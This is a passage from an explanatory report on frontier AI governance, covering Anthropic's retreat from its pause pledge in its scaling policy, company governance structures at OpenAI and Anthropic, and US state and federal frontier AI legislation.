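- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
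- The company had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Instead, it met what it called "an anti-regulatory political climate".
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest of its security standards for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem in the policy itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events.

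Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying on federal AI law, says more bluntly that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop", in a list that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The critics are right about what the company gave up. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew its promise to pause before competition forced it to choose.

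Anthropic already knew about the problem in 2023, when it wrote the footnote specifically to avoid a "race to the bottom". It had since changed its estimates of how much it would give up by keeping the promise and how likely governments were to help.

Game theory only partly supports the company's argument. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still makes the industry somewhat safer, because its rivals also slow down, though not as much. But that model starts with three similar labs, whereas Anthropic expects the labs that overtake it to be less careful.

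Withdrawing a promise openly also has some merit. Anthropic pointed out that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy. It would formally have kept its pledge, and outsiders would have found the retreat much harder to see.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Promise to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
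| A rival is careless | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to pause |
| Basis for decisions | Tests and listed safeguards | A reasoned argument about the level of risk |
| Regular public reporting | Test results after release, where possible | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review of the risk assessment | Not required | Required in some cases |
| Finances | Managed to support a pause | No such promise |

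Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

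These conditions resemble the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they leave out the most dangerous case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, and since version 3.1 the policy has stated that the company remains free to do so. Any company is free to pause, so this statement adds no commitment.

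### Clauses about rivals

Other developers had allowed for this kind of retreat before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for doing so: it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

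Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In a footnote to its version 2 policies, Anthropic also said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, but that it would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

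All three clauses rely on marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what already exists. This reasoning is sound for a single company but can fail when several companies use it. For example, if a careless developer releases a model that creates a 4 per cent chance of disaster, four others might each calculate that relaxing their own safeguards would add only 1 percentage point. If all four do so, the risk doubles to 8 per cent.

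Such a clause could also serve as a threat that keeps rivals careful, as the threat of racing does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a careless company that is already ahead may not mind if others relax their safeguards too.

The clauses differ mainly in what a company must do before it uses them. Under version 3.4, if comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its trust must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also judges industry-wide risk to be high, it must describe its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. These steps make a quiet retreat harder, but Anthropic still judges whether its rivals' models are comparable.

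### The first hard case under the new policy

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had crossed its most important threshold, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required that a model able to dramatically accelerate AI progress have, at a minimum, security that could stop thieves with the resources of a state. By July 2026 the threshold was a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with automation as the plausible cause. If AI would normally improve ninefold in a year, at double the rate it would improve about 81-fold.

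Outsiders had raised the question first. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, used internal data to examine part of Anthropic's August risk assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact the review, but METR says it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

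Around the same time, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet the threshold and that it had sometimes been slow to recognise faster progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then said on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on the progress it expected from future models. It did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have crossed the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

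Anthropic's old policy required the stronger security before the company trained or released a model at that level. Under the new one, it plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models for harmful tendencies and publish reports that outsiders review. It would have to delay only in the two situations that depend on rivals. Neither seems likely, since chief executive Dario Amodei says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

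Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic still postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. This shows that a company can hold back without a binding pledge, but it then decides for itself how long to wait.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

The promises that leading AI companies made to the White House are a broader test than the pledge of Anthropic, a single and unusual company. Seven companies signed in July 2023, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, labelling AI-generated content and reporting on safety. None limited a company's size or its control over computing power.

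Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, and gave one point for each indicator with enough documentation.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, had the six highest scores, each at least 60 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero in that area, and the other five averaged a little over 50 per cent.

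These scores measure what companies published, which may differ greatly from what they did. A company may protect its weights well and say little about it, because publishing the details could help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required any publication. The method can also overrate a company that publishes a convincing description of work it does badly. Wang and colleagues point out that some low scores reflect poorly drafted commitments, since a promise to guard model weights means little to a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

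The scores also cannot establish why Frontier Model Forum members scored highest. They may have taken the pledge more seriously, or they may already have had large safety teams. Finding out would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed. The study shows that the White House asked for promises without creating any way to check them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a progress report about six months after signing, and that governments write promises precise enough to verify.

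At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Chinese and Korean ones, agreed to publish safety frameworks and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This appeared to extend Anthropic's pledge to pause to much of the industry, but each company set its own intolerable level, and no outside body could enforce the promise.

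### Pledges compared with other kinds of oversight

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares voluntary commitments with five other forms of oversight, including American regulation of medical devices, the EU's AI Act and international nuclear inspections, which Rost treats as a model for AI. He rates each form as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six standards from political theory.

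Voluntary commitments did worst, failing four of the six standards: whether those affected could accept the reasons for decisions, whether companies had to answer to anyone, whether affected people could contest decisions, and whether the system would survive a breakdown inside a company. They were strained on the other two, whether outsiders had the power to correct the systems and whether decisions were made at the right level. American medical device regulation was strong or adequate on five of the six.

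The ratings are one person's judgments, and Rost invites others to repeat them. He also admits that his sample cannot show whether voluntary commitments fail because frontier models are hard to oversee or because companies designed weak commitments. The comparison measures whether outsiders can hold a company to account, not whether its models are safer, so it does not show how much a pledge changes behaviour inside the company.

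Rost's paper described self-reporting without outside verification as the only form of accountability. METR's review, published later, added an outside check. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review whenever a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. METR could publicly disagree with the company on an important question, but it could not order the company to do anything.

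### What survived the broken promise

Pledges can still have some effect. Anthropic says that its ASL-3 rules pushed it to build increasingly accurate filters, which block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched them on in May 2025, and version 3.4 of the policy still commits it to maintaining or improving that protection. This is the company's own account, and commercial or legal worries might have led it to build similar filters without the pledge. But the pledge gave staff a deadline and made a missing safeguard a reason to postpone a launch.

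The evidence on withheld models is more mixed. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered with his own list, which included strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos, a more capable model. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can delay one release while racing to build the next. The blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic's choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them, so a model's delay is not clear proof that the pledge caused it.

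The practice of publishing information survived best. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the limits of its own analysis, including the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed a goal for finding weaknesses in its own filters, almost three months early. Anthropic grades itself on these goals and can change them, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it.

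Secrecy still limits what outsiders can check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that when METR published a companion study of how fast Anthropic was progressing, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company had redacted a lot. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons may be genuine, but readers without access cannot judge them.

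The pledge's most lasting effect may be on the law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that such frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for AI. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but GovAI, which published *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for these laws. Anthropic credits Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that became METR, with developing the idea of such frameworks.

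Lawmakers were much more willing to require companies to publish a framework than to require them to pause. These laws can make a company explain how it manages catastrophic risks while letting it decide most of the content. Calvin complains that Anthropic now has a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Carpenter and Moss would ask for proof that industry deliberately steered the laws this way before calling it regulatory capture. Legislators may have adopted company practices because of capture, or because those practices were the most workable model available.

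Even at its strictest, the pledge to pause did not reduce the reward for building the best model. Very few people still decide whether to go ahead. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and one designated officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then report their decision to the board and the trust.

Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should be able to show that no insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", can get round the rules against using it to cause catastrophic harm. This safeguard against misuse by a company's own leaders comes closer to the problem of concentrated power than anything in the 2023 policy. But it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't.

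## OpenAI's nonprofit control and Anthropic's trust: company structure as restraint

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because the people who made it could also change it. Some companies try to solve this problem through their structure, by giving someone else the power to overrule their investors and managers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has tried this since 2019 with a nonprofit, and Anthropic since 2023 with a trust.

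An ordinary share carries cash-flow rights, which are a claim on the company's profits, and control rights, which are a say over its decisions. Shareholders use their control rights mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. A company can separate the two kinds of rights, for example by giving investors all the profits and letting a body that receives none elect the board. That body then has no financial reason to hurry.

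Both companies also use a legal form called the public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form permits directors to put the public first but does not make them accountable to the public. Shareholders still elect the directors unless the company arranges otherwise.

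### OpenAI's cap on profits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which had no shareholders. They announced pledges of $1 billion, but only about $130 million in donations arrived. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed billions for computing power, and in March of that year they created a for-profit arm with an unusual design:

1. Investors put money into the arm and received a claim on its profits, and employees could also hold a stake.
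2. Each investor's total return stopped at a fixed multiple. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so $10 million could earn at most $1 billion.
3. Any profit beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit.
4. The nonprofit's board controlled the arm. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake, and directors with a stake could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

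The cap limited how much a developer's investors could gain from its size, which none of the company pledges did. But it only took effect once returns were very large, so an investor whose money had grown fiftyfold still stood to gain from further growth.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal just before the public did.

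Over the weekend, investors and staff pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors appointed a different interim chief executive instead. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

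Critics take this as proof that a board's formal control is weaker than the power of those who supply capital and staff. A board can give lawful orders, but employees can resign, and OpenAI's computing power belonged to Microsoft. If both went elsewhere, the directors would have little left to control. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

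The events fit this argument, since the board lost within five days although no court overturned the dismissal and no shareholder outvoted the directors. But the dispute was a poor test of whether a board can stop something dangerous. The directors never told the staff in any detail why they had acted, so the staff were not choosing between profit and safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board commissioned to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Altman also had to make concessions. He accepted the investigation and stayed off the board until it ended, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed him, kept his seat.

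The episode shows that a board will struggle to remove a popular chief executive without explaining why. Staff might react differently if a board ordered a delay to one product and gave its reasons.

### The recapitalisation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Funding terms made the change urgent. Investors who put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank later won the right to cut its planned investment sharply if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

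State attorneys general, who supervise charities, gave the nonprofit support that the board had lacked in 2023. OpenAI answered to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. On 28 October 2025 it completed the recapitalisation, which replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares.

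The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. At a valuation of $500 billion, the Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The loss of the cap matters most if OpenAI becomes extremely rich. The table uses an invented figure of $300 billion for the combined old caps of all investors and employees, and it leaves out the extra shares that the Foundation might receive.

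| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $104 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The recapitalisation leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI is modestly successful, but if OpenAI succeeds enough to reshape the economy, trillions of dollars that would have gone to a charity go to private shareholders. It thus removed the part of OpenAI's structure that would have limited the reward for winning the race. The Foundation's percentage stake also shrinks whenever OpenAI sells new shares.

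In return, the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, secured terms about control:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' money.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can order safeguards and can halt the release of a model.
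- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release addresses the problem of November 2023 better than the right to dismiss a chief executive, because the committee can stop one product without putting the whole company's future in doubt.

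The terms of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general may not last. OpenAI expects to go public, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes its offering as the industry's next major listing. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure prevent a listing at a reasonable valuation.

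### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so its founders had to create a check on themselves. They set up a trust, which the lawyers who designed it describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets its trustees elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors and eventually a majority. It has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to the company, they hold no shares in Anthropic and receive none of its profits.

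The trust gained a majority on Anthropic's board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's four directors resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left it with three of the six sitting directors, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. By leaving the seat empty, the trust gave up much of its power, whatever the company's charter provides.

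It is harder to establish who can change the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. But loops found no such provision in the company's charter, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in October. Anthropic had originally presented this power as a failsafe for an untested design. Such a failsafe protects investors from bad trustees, but also from good ones who cost them too much.

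### The listing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the documents for selling its shares to the public. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
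| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
| E | Other employees | Certain limited matters | No |

The co-founders together own about 10 per cent of the company but hold slightly more than half of the general vote, which also decides the board seats that the trust does not fill. The trust makes Anthropic unusual, but other founders have kept control in similar ways. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces the share structure partly to their companies.

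Anthropic also told investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

Anthropic's IPO filing presents safety mostly as a danger to investors. Its 93 pages of risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. This warning makes it easier for Anthropic to put safety first, because shareholders who sue a company often claim that it misled them, and that will be hard to argue if Anthropic does what it said it might. But Anthropic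 also declined to assure investors that it would achieve its purpose, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), which makes it easier to explain a decision not to put safety first.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company and some existing holders sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Reports of the company's value differ because they count different shares. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only the shares already issued and about $1.5 trillion including those promised to employees and others, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The widely reported $2 trillion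 uses the larger count and the opening price of $111.50. The price later fell to around $99.

Amodei promised that day that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." This was another voluntary pledge, vaguer than the one the company had withdrawn in February.

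### Whether the trust could win a dispute

If the trust fills its fourth seat and its directors vote to hold back a model that Amodei wants to release, he and the other founders could not replace those directors through an ordinary shareholder vote, because only the trust elects them. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's staff have a legal way to do what OpenAI's staff could do in 2023 only by threatening to leave. Such a vote would be more orderly than the OpenAI crisis, but the trust would be weakest when management and staff agree, which is when an outside check is most useful.

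Suppliers would also have influence. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion and also supply some of the computing. Other suppliers, such as Nvidia and Broadcom, bought shares alongside the listing. Most of Anthropic's business partners hold stock without votes, but Microsoft had influence over OpenAI in 2023 without a vote.

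On the other hand, Anthropic could afford a pause for some time. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and the private sale to its suppliers brought in about $105 billion more. Its commitments for the next twelve months come to $69.8 billion, about a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so a long halt in sales would quickly become a crisis if it didn't have this cash. As it is, the directors could hold back a model for months without raising more money. The pressure on them would come from the share price and from employees whose wealth depends on it.

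### Which terms can be enforced, and by whom

The reply to the critics is that OpenAI's nonprofit lost in 2023 but kept its control in 2025, against the wishes of investors who could have taken back billions. It succeeded because two public officials had legal authority over it that investors could not buy or outvote. The value of a provision like this depends on who can enforce it in court and whether those people can agree to drop it.

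| Term | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Foundation chooses the company's directors | The Foundation's board | All but one of its members also sat on the company's board when the deal closed |
| OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | The committee, backed by the attorneys general | It relies on the company for information |
| OpenAI's other undertakings to the two states | The attorneys general | They can agree to change the terms |
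| Anthropic's trust elects most directors | The trustees | Founders and employees may be able to overrule it |
| Directors balance profit against the public benefit, at both companies | Shareholders with a large enough holding | People whom the company harms cannot sue over it |

Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million when that is less. At Anthropic's listing price, 2 per cent would be about $22 billion, so the listing allowed many more people to sue. But only investors can sue, and most of them want a higher share price. Courts also defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

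Private lawsuits have so far achieved less than the attorneys general have. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 over what he called a betrayal of its charitable mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it that October.

No attorney general supervises Anthropic as a charity, so outsiders can do little about its founders, who could use their power to resist a reckless investor or a careful one. If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, their special share generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders. Once most of the founders have left, that share disappears and the board splits into three groups that face election in different years, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This makes a hostile takeover slower. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run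 the company from then on, and the trustees will still choose their own successors.

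## Frontier AI bills in the United States and the lobbying over them

Delaware and California could impose terms on OpenAI because it had started as a charity. Most frontier developers have no such supervisor, so a government that wants to bind them needs a new law. American legislators have been writing bills to do this since 2024, first in the states and then in Congress. The strictest state bill failed, and those that passed mainly require companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The federal government has spent two years trying to override state AI laws.

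### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, as the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) explained, and that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Their developers would have had these duties:

- Before training a model, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely.
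- Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage.
- Hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that sold computing power for training such models, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the industry. California's attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and then $300 million.

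OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did the Chamber of Commerce and several California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that rules on catastrophic risk belonged at the federal level. Meta and others worried about the bill's effect on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because developers might be liable for what other people did with them. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply.

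Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop a planned regulatory division and bar the state from suing developers before harm occurred. Wiener's August amendments largely did both, though the attorney general could still act against an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (California Governor's Office, 2024). He mainly argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also objected that it ignored whether a model was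 used for anything risky. Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly thanked him (van der Watt, *California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 AI safety bill*).

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on similar ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

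SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

California's enacted law lacks SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown requirement, yearly audit and fines tied to training costs. Companies now write most of their own obligations, which the attorney general can enforce. Anthropic, for example, may be fined for breaking its published framework while it is in force, but it can rewrite the framework beforehand as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

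New York made a similar retreat within a single bill. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it in December, and the legislature enacted them early in 2026. The amended act closely follows California's SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It goes further than SB 53 by requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and by creating an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

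Illinois followed in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The sponsors of the later federal bill listed SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws their bill would displace.

### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then turned to executive action, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with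 "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be partly invalid.

None of this is a statute, and critics such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, say neither the president nor the commission can erase a state law without one. The pressure still had effects in Colorado, whose 2024 act dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not with frontier models. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complains in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the new version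 drops important safety and testing requirements. The suits were not the only reason for the rewrite, since legislators had already postponed the original act and argued over how to change it.

In Utah, the White House opposed a bill from its own party. HB 286, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia won a state Senate seat that November and plans to bring the bill back.

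The case for pre-emption is about cost. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that fifty sets of definitions would burden small companies most and drive some services out of certain states. The association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about productivity. The frontier laws are a weak example of a confusing patchwork, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are very similar.

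Opponents of federal preemption answer that a national law passed today will soon be out of date. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of one proposed freeze, at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections so that federal and state law rarely conflict.

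The effect of pre-emption depends on whether the federal rule is a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a federal law requires incident reports within 72 hours, while one state allows 15 days and another requires a report within 24 hours. A ceiling overrides both state rules, while a floor overrides only the 15-day rule, so companies in the stricter state must still report within 24 hours.

### The federal drafts of 2026

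On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire private auditors, licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department, to check them twice a year. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

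Few organised groups fully supported the draft. NetChoice, a technology trade group, backed the overall effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety, called the override of state law a "generational mistake". Two union presidents rejected the whole draft, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The Washington Examiner reported that existing state frontier laws would survive, but Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those of California, New York and Illinois while letting state attorneys general enforce the new standards.

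Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's core into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill covers every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, even one with no revenue, and adds duties for larger companies. They would have 72 hours, not 15 days, to report an incident. The bill would block new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. It dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protection.

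Its main addition was a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that a catastrophe is imminent. A suspension could last 45 days at first and then 90. Defying the order could cost $10 million a day.

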